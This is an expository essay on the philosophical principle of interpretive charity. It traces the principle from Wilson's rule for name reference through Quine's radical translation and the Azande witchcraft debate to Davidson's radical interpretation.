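# The Principle of Interpretive Charity and Its Limits

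## What interpretive charity is, and the first case: whom Charles means by "Caesar"

Interpretive charity is the practice of presuming, while working out what people mean, that they are largely right, rational or sensible. Philosophers call the corresponding rule the principle of charity. It says that, other things equal, an interpreter should prefer readings on which the speaker is right or rational. When someone says "I'm dead" at the end of a long shift, listeners follow the rule without noticing and take the speaker to mean "I'm exhausted". In the 1960s and 1970s the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson gave the principle a large role in their accounts of translation and meaning, and writers on critical reasoning soon adopted it as advice for reading arguments. The term comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who in 1959 needed a rule for deciding whom a proper name stands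 for.

Wilson's wider subject was whether there is anything to an individual beyond its properties. He thought the world would be no different if Brutus had all of Caesar's properties and Caesar had all of Brutus's, and to defend this he had to explain how a name picks out one individual. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, a doctoral thesis on theories of meaning, works through the example of a man called Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar". We understand all his other words but know no Roman history, so we look for the person who fits the statements, in principle by examining every individual in the universe. One man fits four of them, and another, Boudica's husband Prasutagus, fits the fifth.

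| What Charles says of "Caesar" | Julius Caesar | Prasutagus |
|---|---|---|
| He conquered Gaul | true | false |
| He crossed the Rubicon | true | false |
| He died by murder on the Ides of March | true | false |
| He had an addiction to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) | true | false |
| He had Boudica for a wife | false | true |
| Statements that come out true | 4 | 1 |

Wilson's rule is to choose "that individual which will make the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". Four of Charles's five statements are true of Julius Caesar and only the last is true of Prasutagus, so "Caesar" means Julius Caesar. All five would be true if "Caesar" could refer to Prasutagus in the last statement. But Wilson's rule assigns the name one bearer throughout, so the charitable interpretation still leaves Charles with a false belief about Caesar's marriage.

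Under Wilson's rule, a name refers to whatever makes more of the speaker's statements true than any other candidate does, even if most of those statements are false. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, gives the example of a speaker with fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle". Seven are true of one man, and no more than six are true of anyone else. The name then refers to the first man, although eight of the fifteen beliefs are false of him. Davidson makes a separate, better-known claim that we must count speakers right in most matters, but Jackman denies that it supports Wilson's rule. Many different readings might leave a speaker mostly right, and Davidson's arguments give no reason to pick the one that makes the speaker right most often.

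Simple counting also leads to problems quickly. Suppose Charles adds that Caesar was king of the Iceni, that he was a Briton, and that the historian Tacitus mentions him by name just once. All three statements fit Prasutagus (the online history *Boudica's Rebellion* confirms the detail about Tacitus), and none fits Julius Caesar. Four of Charles's statements now fit each man, so the rule doesn't settle whom he means. If he made one more statement that fit only Prasutagus, the rule would imply that he had been talking about Prasutagus all along. Yet the first two additions say nearly the same thing, and it would be odd if Charles could change whom he was talking about by repeating himself.

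Jackman's solution is to weigh beliefs by how entrenched they are instead of counting them. One belief is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of the two is false. Weighing also handles a problem that makes counting unworkable. Anyone who thinks John has exactly three dogs is committed to his having fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. If Charles learned that no one man did everything on his list, he would presumably give up the belief about the marriage.

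### Why the rule matters beyond names

Wilson's example is easy for the interpreter because Charles's other words are already clear. Siantonas points out that the method depends on this, since we can't use the first statement to work out whom to look for unless we understand "conquered Gaul".

If Charles instead spoke a language nobody had studied, we would lose that help and could tell only which sentences he accepts as true. Philosophers call this attitude "holding true", and an observer can notice it before knowing what the sentence means. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains that whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what he believes and what he takes the sentence to mean. If he believes that a horse is passing, and that a certain sentence means that a horse is passing, he will infer that the sentence is true. We could work out either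 the belief or the meaning if we knew the other, but at the start we know neither.

Suppose Charles accepts a sentence whenever a horse goes by. The sentence may mean that a horse is passing, in which case he is right, or that a cow is passing, in which case he mistakes horses for cows. Both readings fit everything we have seen. Watching him with more horses won't settle the matter, because we can attribute any strange belief to him and still fit his behavior if we give his sentence a strange enough meaning.

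Charity breaks the deadlock by fixing one of the two unknowns. If we assume that Charles is mostly right about what is in front of him, we can rule out the cow reading. Davidson described his method as "holding belief constant as far as possible while solving for the meaning". In his version, the interpreter should find speakers largely consistent and responsive to the same features of the world as the interpreter. For Davidson, what began as a rule for choosing the bearer of a name had become a condition of understanding anybody. Quine had already proposed a similar maxim for translators, that beyond a certain point a speaker's silliness is less likely than a bad translation.

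### Different principles under one name

Under Wilson's rule, an interpreter counts the speaker's truths and ignores how he came by them. Siantonas imagines that Charles memorised eight sentences about Caesar in his youth, half of them false, and has since luckily forgotten most of the false ones. His record now looks respectable, but he deserves no credit for it. Other versions of charity favour the reading on which the speaker's beliefs are most reasonable given his evidence. A reasonable belief can still be false. If Charles believes that Caesar married Boudica because of a misprint in a good schoolbook, his belief is false but sensible. Ludwig mentions the extreme case of Descartes's evil demon, whose victim reasons flawlessly and is wrong about almost everything in the surrounding world. An interpreter who wants truth above all is under pressure to reinterpret the victim's words until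 they come out true, while one who looks for reasonableness can let the errors stand. Siantonas favours reasonableness, and argues that we make most sense of people when we find them believing well.

Charity might be a good method for finding out what words mean when something else determines their meaning, or it might be part of what determines it. In the first case, it is like counting a tree's rings, which reveals the tree's age but doesn't determine it. In the second, fitting the most statements is what makes Julius Caesar the man Charles is talking about. Siantonas and Jackman both read Wilson in the second way. Wilson asked how words "hook up" with things, and a search through everyone in the universe is useless as practical advice. Jackman reads Quine's 1960 maxim as only a method.

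If charity is only a method of interpretation, it can sometimes give wrong answers, but if it is a claim about what meaning consists in, a wrong answer is a counterexample. The philosopher Saul Kripke offered a famous one. The name "Gödel" could still refer to the logician Gödel even if everything we believe about him were false of him and true of somebody else. Wilson's count would assign the name to the other man. Jackman replies that the count omits an assumption people make, mostly without saying so, that memories and reports lead back causally to whoever they are about. So much else depends on this assumption that it outweighs a few beliefs about Gödel, and the weighted rule therefore gives the same answer as Kripke. This reply works, but it makes the weighted rule harder to refute than Wilson's count. Jackman treats our reactions to such cases as part of what it is to hold the assumption,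 so it is hard to say which verdict about a name the rule could not accommodate.

People also practise charity for different purposes. In *The Paradox of Charity*, Lewiński distinguishes the philosophers' principle, without which an interpreter could not understand a foreign speaker at all, from the one Michael Scriven gave students of argument in 1976. Scriven's reader already understands the language but should still choose the best interpretation of a passage over the worst, partly because criticism ought to be fair and partly because an author can easily fix a badly worded argument to meet an objection. A reader who ignores this advice may be unfair or imprudent, but still understands the words. According to teaching notes from Lander University, charity can also come down to respect for an author and basic fairness in some kinds of discourse.

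How an interpreter treats Charles's remark about Boudica depends on the interpreter's purpose. Someone trying to understand him counts the remark among his beliefs and marks it false. Someone assessing his essay on the fall of the Roman Republic might set it aside, because the argument doesn't need it. A friend will assume that he mixed up two history lessons, and won't think him a fool or a liar. The reasons for charity do not transfer from one purpose to another. Even if we had to presume Charles mostly right about horses and rain to understand him at all, that would be no reason to think him honest.

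### Presumptions and defeaters

A presumption is something one may take for granted until there is sufficient evidence against it. Evidence that removes a presumption is a defeater. Suppose a colleague comes back from lunch and says, "The bank's closed today." Her listener presumes that she means the place that keeps his money, and that she is right. Then he walks past and sees customers at the counter. This rebuts the presumption by showing that what he took for granted is false. Suppose instead he had learned only that she never went near the bank and was relying on last year's holiday calendar. The bank might still be closed, but her saying so would no longer be a reason to think it. Philosophers call this kind of defeater undercutting.

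The customers at the counter show that something in his reading is wrong, but not which part. His colleague may be mistaken about the bank, or she may have meant the river bank, where she likes to eat her sandwiches and which the council has fenced off. Belief and meaning trade off here as they did with the horse. Charity favours the river bank, and that is a good reading if she has mud on her shoes. But if she has never been known to eat outdoors, the only reason to choose it is that it makes her right.

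How much a defeater can remove depends on the version of charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a defeater can overturn any particular belief attribution that charity leads us to make, but not the principle itself, because on Davidson's account every interpretation presupposes it. Finding that a speaker is wrong about the bank is therefore no reason to stop presuming that people are largely right. The presumption is weaker in the analysis of arguments. Lewiński endorses the argumentation theorist Trudy Govier's view that close attention to what a person actually said, including any irony and qualifications, comes before any presumption that the person was being reasonable.

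Anyone who relies on charity should be able to say what they presume about the speaker, what entitles them to presume it, and what evidence would make them give it up. Wilson's interpreter presumes that the speaker's statements containing a name are true, as far as any single bearer allows. The interpreter gives up a choice of bearer if another candidate fits more of those statements or, in Jackman's revised version, if another candidate fits the ones Charles would be last to abandon.

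Wilson's account is weakest in justifying the interpreter's presumption, since he gives hardly any argument for his rule beyond its plausibility in examples like this one. Siantonas suggests on his behalf that we could treat Charles's assertions as if they were stipulations, so that "Caesar conquered Gaul" works like "Let 'Caesar' refer to whoever conquered Gaul". The best candidate is then whoever meets the most conditions. This again assumes that we already understand the rest of what Charles says. Jackman starts from how people interpret themselves. When they discover that two of their beliefs cannot both be true, they keep the one they hold more firmly, and so they understand their own words in whatever way preserves it. An interpreter who wants to capture their point of view should do the same. This is a fair reason to respect Charles's priorities in deciding whom he is talking about,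 but not to expect that what he says about the man will be true.

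## Quine: translating people who seem to contradict themselves

Wilson's interpreter understood everything Charles said except one name, but the translator Quine imagined in *Word and Object* (1960) starts out understanding nothing. She is a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned, with no interpreter and no related language to guess from. She can observe only how the speakers behave and what happens around them. Quine called her task radical translation, and he wanted to know how much of what we call meaning such observations could settle. Charity becomes relevant because she will eventually write down a translation on which the speakers believe something absurd, and she will have to decide whether they really believe it or her translation is wrong.

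A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. To test it, she asks him "Gavagai?" in many situations, with rabbits and without, and records whether he assents, dissents or does neither. This works better than waiting for him to say more. If his language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", he will volunteer only one of them when he sees a white rabbit, and she won't learn that he would have accepted the other two.

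To do that, Quine's linguist must be able to tell yes from no. Suppose people answer her questions with "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat back to them what they have just volunteered, and if they mostly respond "Evet", that word probably means "yes". She can also answer their remarks with each word in turn and see which they react to better. She is already assuming that speakers will stand by a remark a few seconds after making it. If the rest of her translation goes badly, she can swap the meanings of the two words and start again.

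### Stimulus meaning

A speaker's assent is useful to the linguist only if the situation prompted it. Someone who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will say yes all day when asked about it, so if a rabbit passes as he answers, the rabbit didn't prompt his assent. In Quine's test, the linguist asks her question, shows the speaker something, and asks again. If his answer changes from no to yes, what he saw prompted the assent.

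The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the set of all stimulations that would prompt him to assent to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the set that would prompt him to dissent, and the two together are the sentence's stimulus meaning. Quine used "stimulations" to mean things like patterns of light reaching the eye. He defined stimulus meaning in terms of these rather than objects such as rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same response as a real one.

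The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" because "Gavagai" has nearly the same stimulus meaning for the speaker as "Rabbit" has for her. The match is never perfect. He may assent when he sees only a movement in the grass, because he saw rabbits there earlier or because he recognises a local fly that lives around rabbits and that she has never noticed. He may dissent when the rabbit's ears are in plain view, because he thinks she is asking whether there is anything to shoot. In each case she keeps her translation and explains the mismatch by something he knows or has misunderstood. Quine doubted that she could draw a sharp line between what "Gavagai" means to people there and what they all happen to know about rabbits.

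### Finding the words for "not" and "and"

Quine thought the linguist could identify some logical words by the same method. A word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. A word means "and" if people assent to two sentences joined by it exactly when they assent to each one. He specified short sentences because people get confused by long ones.

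To see the tests at work, let us invent some vocabulary. The linguist already has "Plim" for "It's raining", and she suspects that "bo" means "not" and "ka" means "and". If she is right, she should get these answers:

| Situation | Gavagai? | Plim? | Bo gavagai? | Gavagai ka plim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit in the rain | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A rabbit, dry weather | yes | no | no | no |
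| Rain, no rabbit | no | yes | yes | no |
| Neither | no | no | yes | no |

Suppose a visitor tells the linguist that these people happily believe contradictions, because they assent to "Gavagai ka bo gavagai", which her manual translates as "There's a rabbit and there isn't". If "bo" means "not", speakers who assent to "Gavagai" will dissent from "Bo gavagai", and vice versa. They will then dissent from one half of the long sentence whatever they see, and if "ka" means "and", they will dissent from the whole. Since they assent to it, at least one of the two words has failed the test that justified its translation. Evidence that people accept the sentence therefore counts against translating it as "p and not p".

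Quine also gave examples from Spanish and English. "No hay nada" translates word for word as "There isn't nothing", so a translator who enjoys paradox could accuse a Spaniard who says it of ignoring the law of double negation. A more sensible translator treats "no" and "nada" as two halves of a single negative. When an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we suppose that he takes the question in two senses. Quine was arguing against the doctrine that some peoples have a "prelogical mentality" and tolerate contradictions that we cannot. The French anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl proposed this doctrine but eventually gave it up.

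### How likely is a silly speaker?

Quine drew his maxim for translators from these cases. When assertions look startlingly false, the cause is probably a hidden difference of language. He cited Wilson's rule in a footnote, but his own reason was that extreme silliness is less likely than bad translation. He gave no numbers for these probabilities, so the ones below are only illustrative.

Say there is a 10% chance that the manual is wrong about the words in question. If it is wrong, the odd assent has a probability of 0.2. If it is right, the speaker really has accepted something absurd, and the probability of that is 0.001. The odds of mistranslation, once the linguist has heard the assent, are

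(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001) = 0.02 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 22 to 1.

She began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her manual. She then heard one strange answer that is 200 times more likely if the manual is wrong, so the odds are now about 22 to 1 against it.

Three things could reverse the result. First, the manual could be very well tested. With the other numbers unchanged, the linguist should side with her manual once the chance that it is wrong falls below about 0.5%. Second, the kind of silliness involved could be more common than it looks. If people who mean exactly what the manual says would still give such answers more than about 2% of the time, silliness becomes the better explanation. They might be joking or reciting a proverb, and experiments on faulty reasoning have found that some errors are very common. Third, the manual could contain an error that wouldn't produce the odd answer. For example,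 a mistake about the names of trees wouldn't explain a contradiction about rabbits.

Repeating the question helps to rule out slips. A tired speaker will probably correct himself the next morning, whereas a mistranslated sentence will get the same "yes" every day. But a speaker who sincerely holds an absurd belief will also keep saying "yes", so the linguist can't distinguish that belief from a mistranslation by asking again. She has to find a different translation and see whether it also works in the ordinary sentences where the old one did well. She can easily show that the manual is probably wrong somewhere, because that claim covers so many possible mistakes.

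Quine had a second argument about the laws of logic, which doesn't rest on probability. We learn words like "and" and "all" only from the sentences in which people use them. Anyone who drops a logical law changes the truth or falsity of so many of those sentences that nothing is left to fix what the word means. On this argument, it would be a mistake to assign a probability of even 0.001 to a speaker who accepts "p and not p", because there would be no such speaker. Jackman's reading of the maxim as only a method fits the first argument much better than the second.

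### The Azande and inherited witchcraft

Philosophers have tried out these ideas on a real people for decades. The anthropologist Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, drew on twenty months among the Azande, who live around the Nile–Uele divide in central Africa and put practically every death down to a witch. They believe that witches have a special substance in their bodies, and that it passes from father to son and from mother to daughter. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the trouble this seems to cause:

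1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
3. A clan is a group of people related through the male line.
4. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
5. So every man in the clan is a witch.

The Azande seem to accept the first four statements and refuse the fifth. In his 1937 book on them, Evans-Pritchard wrote that they "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions".

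The argument has a gap. The second statement implies that the witch's sons and grandsons have the substance, but not that his father or cousins do. To conclude that the whole clan are witches, we must add that a man can get the substance only from his father, so that the witch's forefathers had it all the way back to the founder. The Azande may well believe this too, but anyone who accuses them of inconsistency has to show that they do.

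Refusing a conclusion is also different from asserting a contradiction. The philosopher Merrilee Salmon, whose 1978 paper French discusses, points out that the Azande have a post-mortem test for witchcraft, and that its past results would lead them to say that not everyone is a witch. So their beliefs do conflict, if we have the premises right. But this is still far from the visitor's story about the rabbit, because nobody reports that the Azande assent to a sentence and its negation at the same time.

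The Azande can be strict about contradictions. To find out who is bewitching whom, they give poison to a chicken and take its death or survival as the answer. They then test a second chicken, and accept the verdict only if one bird dies and the other lives. By Quine's standards this is good evidence that their "yes" and "no" exclude each other as ours do.

The maxim therefore gives little reason to suspect Evans-Pritchard's translations. He had lived with the people he was translating, and their strange behaviour was only a failure to draw a conclusion from their beliefs, which is common everywhere. Suppose people who hold such premises fail to draw the conclusion one time in five. The 0.001 in the earlier calculation then becomes 0.2, the same as the figure for a bad manual. The report is now equally likely under either explanation, so the odds return to 9 to 1 that the manual is right.

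Evans-Pritchard's own explanation is that the question hardly comes up. He says the Azande do not ask the oracle whether a man is a witch, only whether his witchcraft is making a particular person ill at the moment. To them, anyone may be a witch, and it doesn't matter much until he harms you. He describes witchcraft as so ordinary that a Zande would be surprised not to meet it daily. People with this outlook have no reason to work out which members of the clan are witches.

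When somebody presses the argument, the Azande have answers. Some say that a man's witchcraft substance can be "cool" and do nothing, and others say that only a witch's very close relatives inherit it. Salmon, and later Timm Triplett, took this as ordinary logic, since the Azande find the conclusion unacceptable and reject one of the premises. Richard Jennings objected that these were individuals' improvised replies, with no place in established Zande thought, and that Evans-Pritchard never reports the Azande revising their beliefs. For Jennings, a contradiction is a problem when it gets in the way of action. We can't both take the umbrella and leave it at home, but nothing a Zande has to do depends on whether his distant cousins are witches.

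The charitable reading requires only that the Azande reason much as other people do, not that their beliefs were consistent all along, as Salmon claims. Another episode in French supports this weaker claim. After a death, the victim's family uses magic to kill the witch responsible. When the witch dies, his own family blames witchcraft and takes revenge, so the same death counts as both a just punishment and a new murder. Families keep the names of their victims secret, so they seldom notice the contradiction, but the princes knew the outcome of every case in their provinces. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura about it, the prince understood the objection, smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system, but carried on as before.

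Roy Sorensen, in *Zande Sorites* (2014), instead treats the inheritance argument as a sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet if we keep going we end up with a single grain. Most people accept each step, reject the conclusion and can't say where the mistake is. If the chain from father to son works the same way, the Azande are doing what most people do with a sorites. I see no reason here for a translator to reinterpret their words.

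### Could a people have a different logic?

Some philosophers have taken the Azande as evidence that logic varies between cultures. David Cooper proposed in 1975 that the Azande reason about witchcraft in a three-valued logic, in which a statement may be true, false or indeterminate. If the statement about inheritance is indeterminate, nobody has to accept what follows from it. Salmon replied that Cooper had confused statements that are hard to test with statements that nobody could test even in principle. French agrees with her about Cooper's system but points out that there are other logics. In a paraconsistent logic, for instance, a person can accept a contradiction without being committed to every other statement.

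French's own proposal focuses on the kind of belief involved and does not change the logic. The Azande told Evans-Pritchard that they did not really understand how witchcraft works, and suggested that he ask an older man or a witch doctor. French compares this with the way most of us believe in electricity. Someone who accepts a half-understood idea as roughly right has less reason to worry when it conflicts with another. This is a problem for any interpreter who starts from the sentences people hold true, because assent may sometimes express a weaker attitude than holding a sentence true.

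Quine held that a people could have different logical words, but could not use our "not" and "and" while rejecting the laws that govern them. If no word in the language passes the test for "not", the linguist can record how speakers use the nearest one, which will be a different connective and perhaps a useful one. In 1970 Quine applied the same reasoning to logicians who want to reform classical logic. *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* gives his position in two slogans, that to deny the doctrine is to change the subject, and that "an illogical culture is a mistranslated one".

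Many readers thought Quine was going back on his earlier views. He had denied that any statement is true purely because of what it means, and had held that we could revise even logic if we had reason to. The philosopher Amanda Bryant argues that the conflict is only apparent. One way to reconcile the two positions is to accept that changing the subject can be a good idea. We might adopt a new connective in place of "not" because science goes better with it, while admitting that the word no longer means what it did.

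A harder case for Quine is that of logicians who say that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and not true. They use "not" like everyone else when they talk about rabbits, rain and train times. Quine's second argument implies that they have changed the meaning of the word, but his first suggests that they haven't, since we are very unlikely to have misunderstood "not" in our colleagues' English. It seems more natural to say that they hold a surprising theory about a very strange sentence. If so, an interpreter can sometimes recognise a disagreement about logic, provided the speakers agree with her about nearly everything else.

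### What charity leaves undecided

Even when the linguist has translated "Gavagai" as a whole sentence and found the words for "not" and "and", she does not know what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage, and pointing at one means pointing at the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a second translator who writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" and finds that all the evidence for "Lo, a rabbit" supports his version equally well.

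Pointing twice and asking, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit stage, because the linguist must first decide which of the speakers' expressions means "is the same as". If she translates an expression that way, the speakers' answers will suggest that gavagais are rabbits, but the same answers will suggest rabbit stages if she translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine called such pairings of words analytical hypotheses. He argued that two complete sets of them could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences.

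Charity rules out a translation manual on which people say "Lo, an owl" whenever they see a rabbit. It doesn't settle whether they mean rabbits or rabbit parts, because the two translations attribute different beliefs to the speakers but the same number of errors and no contradictions. A linguist will choose "rabbit" anyway, because short words usually stand for whole, conspicuous things. Quine thought this was a sensible working rule but not a discovery about the speakers, because he believed there was no further fact for the linguist to get wrong.

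This is a problem for the argument from probability. A translation can have some probability of being "bad" only if there is something for it to be wrong about. There is for the whole sentence "Gavagai" and for "not" and "and", because speakers' assents and dissents can show that the linguist has made a mistake. For sentences further from observation, Quine relied more on simplicity. He imagined a sentence that a whole community accepts without question and that the linguist's manual translates as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". The linguist may keep this translation if avoiding it would make the rest of her manual much more complicated. So she can attribute exotic beliefs to a people, but she should do so reluctantly.

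In his later work, notably *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine gave empathy a larger role. No two people have the same arrangement of nerve endings, and he had come to think that the linguist did not need any match between her own stimulations and the speaker's. Instead, she imagines herself in the speaker's place and asks what she would be inclined to say. Parents do much the same when they judge whether a child has used a word correctly.

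Empathy explains why "rabbit" comes to mind so much sooner than "undetached rabbit-part". It also makes better sense of some mistakes. A brown hat in long grass may look just like a rabbit from where the speaker stands, and a linguist who imagines his view will accept that he is mistaken rather than look for a translation of "Gavagai" that covers hats. But she relies on her own sense of what she would say in his place, so two linguists with different habits of thought could end up with different translation manuals that work equally well in conversation. Quine accepted this and continued to hold that translation is indeterminate.

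## Davidson: working out from nothing what a speaker means and believes

Quine's linguist ends up with a manual that pairs other people's sentences with her own. Such a manual can be correct without telling its reader what the sentences mean. Someone who speaks only English could learn from a phrasebook that the German "Es regnet" translates the Turkish "Yağmur yağıyor" without finding out that both sentences are about rain. Davidson wanted to explain what it takes to understand a speaker, so his interpreter has to state, in her own words, the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true. He called this radical interpretation and set it out in a 1973 paper of the same name. Like the linguist, the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the language or of what its speakers believe.

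Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, identifies two questions behind Davidson's project: what knowledge would enable someone to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without already assuming facts about meaning. Davidson answered that the interpreter would need a theory of truth for the speaker's language, and that the evidence would be which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he only wanted to make explicit what knowledge understanding requires. He did not suppose that listeners have such a theory in their heads.

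### Kurt in the rain

Davidson's example is a man called Kurt, who says "Es regnet". *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, an exposition on The Philosophy Forum, explains that the interpreter can't use Kurt's meanings, beliefs or intentions as evidence, because those are what she is trying to discover. She has to rely on what any onlooker could observe.

The interpreter begins with a single record: on Saturday at noon Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, and it is raining near him. Kurt could utter the sentence without holding it true, perhaps to rehearse a line in a play or to stop his sister from borrowing his bicycle. Davidson assumed that the interpreter could tell from Kurt's behaviour whether he held it true.

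Next she collects records of other speakers and other times. She needs dry days as well as wet ones, since a sentence that people accept in all weathers would tell her nothing about rain. If the records fit, she generalises:

> Speakers of Kurt's language hold "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.

This is only roughly right, because somebody will occasionally mistake a garden sprinkler for a shower. It is also only about what people accept. The interpreter wants to know when the sentence is true, so she takes a further step:

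> "Es regnet", spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time.

Philosophers call a statement of this form a T-sentence. It mentions the speaker and the time because "Es regnet" can be true in Hamburg and false in Munich, or true at noon and false by one o'clock.

The interpreter needs charity to get from the generalisation to the T-sentence. Just as Charles's sentence about the passing horse might have meant that a cow was passing, "Es regnet" might mean that it is snowing, if Kurt and his neighbours mistake all rain for snow. She rules this out by assuming that people who accept "Es regnet" in the rain are right to accept it. The same assumption would expose a bad guess, because if she had supposed that the sentence was about sunshine, she would soon find people accepting it under dark clouds.

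### From one sentence to a whole language

German has no longest sentence, so the interpreter can't deal with its sentences one at a time. She needs a finite list of entries for words, with rules for combining them, from which she can work out the truth conditions of sentences she has never heard. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s how to do this for the artificial languages of logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its article on Davidson's philosophy of language, illustrates the method with "Schnee ist weiss". With a rule for "und" added, the entries might be:

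- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- A thing satisfies "x ist weiss" if and only if it is white.
- A sentence that joins two others with "und" is true if and only if both of them are true.

Together with the T-sentence for "Es regnet", these imply that if Kurt says "Schnee ist weiss und es regnet" at noon, he speaks truly if and only if snow is white and it is raining near him at noon. The 21 entries for ten nouns, ten predicates and "und" cover 10,100 sentences, of which 100 are simple and 10,000 join two simple sentences with "und".

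Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth. In his T-sentences, the words after "if and only if" had to translate the sentence in quotation marks. Davidson's interpreter can't apply this test because she doesn't yet know which sentences translate which. So Davidson reversed the order of explanation, treating truth as already understood and requiring only that the T-sentences be true.

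This seems to allow absurd results. Since snow is white and grass is green, the T-sentence ""Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green" is true, but nobody would say that the German sentence is about grass. Davidson replied that an entry for one word affects every sentence containing it. If the interpreter reaches the absurd result by assigning grass to "Schnee", she will have to count Kurt as mistaken when he points at fresh snow and says "Das ist Schnee". Davidson also required T-sentences to hold as laws, and so to cover situations that have never come up. The T-sentence about grass fails this requirement, because if snow were black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

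The interpreter would look first for the logical structure of the language, much as Quine's linguist looked for "not" and "and". She would then turn to sentences like "Es regnet", whose truth depends on where and when someone says them. Other sentences, such as those about justice or the distant past, would come last because she can't check them against her surroundings. To interpret them, she has to rely on what she has learned about their words from easier sentences.

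### The ketch and the yawl

A ketch and a yawl are both two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asks us to imagine watching a ketch sail by when a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The companion may have mistaken the boat for a yawl. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he doesn't use the word "yawl" quite as we do.

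We have to put the oddity somewhere. If "yawl" has its usual meaning, the companion has a false belief about the boat, and if his belief is true, the word has an unusual meaning. Davidson called holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief. To separate them we need more boats:

| Reading | His belief about this boat | What he says when a real yawl passes | What he does after a closer look at the ketch |
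|---|---|---|---|
| He mistook the ketch for a yawl | false | "yawl" | takes it back |
| By "yawl" he means a ketch | true | something else | stands by it |
| By "yawl" he means either kind of boat | true | "yawl" | stands by it |

Charity favours the two readings on which he is right, but to choose between them the interpreter has to hear what he says about the next yawl. She interprets the rest of his speech in the same way. She uses a first guess about his beliefs to assign meanings, uses those meanings to correct her view of his beliefs, and repeats this until the two fit.

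The companion might also say that he means whatever sailors mean by "yawl", and had always thought that this was one. In that case he sees the boat correctly and uses the word with its usual meaning, but has a false belief about what yawls are. Davidson held that when people think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts. This seems too strong for the case at the harbour, because the companion's willingness to let sailors correct him is good evidence that he means what they mean. Davidson's claim is more persuasive when there are no experts to defer to, as when a whole community accepts a sentence that strikes the interpreter as bizarre.

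Davidson used the example to argue against the idea that different peoples might have conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience, so different that neither could translate the other. We can suspect our companion of misusing "yawl" only because we agree with him about boats, masts and the sea. If we agreed about nothing, we would have no reason to think he was talking about boats. Similarly, Evans-Pritchard could tell that he disagreed with the Azande about witches because he agreed with them about chickens, poison and death.

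### Coherence and correspondence

In his later work, Davidson divided charity into two principles. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find a speaker largely rational in what he believes and how he acts on it. The principle of correspondence requires her to find him largely right about his surroundings. Davidson explained the division more simply in an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, saying that we can't understand people unless we see them as logical in roughly the way we are and as sharing a world with us.

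Coherence matters even for a belief as simple as Kurt's. To credit him with believing that it is raining, we must assume he also believes that rain is water and falls from the sky. If he wants to stay dry, we expect him to look for an umbrella or a doorway. Suppose he instead denies that anything is falling, waters the garden to keep it dry, and says that rain is a kind of furniture. We would soon doubt that he was thinking about rain, and if the rest of his behavior were like this, we would doubt that he had any beliefs.

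Correspondence is harder to state. Ludwig finds three versions of it in Davidson's writings: that speakers mostly agree with the interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that their beliefs, especially those prompted by their surroundings, are mostly true. He argues that only the version about beliefs gives the interpreter what she needs. If she knew only that the sentences Kurt accepts are mostly true, "Es regnet" could express any truth, such as that Hamburg is in Germany. But if his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, and he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining and not otherwise, the belief behind his acceptance is probably about rain.

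Even this requires one condition to stand out from the others, because whenever it rains, drops are also falling and a cloud is losing water. Davidson, like Quine, accepted that several different theories might fit everything a speaker does, but he still thought an interpreter could be right or wrong about what the speaker means. He compared the rival theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures but keep the same pattern of hotter and colder. On this view, a speaker's meaning is the pattern that all the successful theories share.

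Davidson's occasional advice to maximise agreement is misleading, because people have no definite number of beliefs to count, as Jackman's example of John's dogs showed, and because agreement sometimes makes an interpretation worse. Suppose Kurt is in a cellar, hears water hissing from a broken pipe and says "Es regnet", while the interpreter can see from upstairs that the street is dry. She could make his statement true by taking it to mean that something is hissing. It is much better to conclude that he is wrong about the rain, since anyone in that cellar might have made the same mistake. Richard Grandy had argued in 1973 that interpreters should aim to make speakers intelligible rather than to make as many of their beliefs as possible true.

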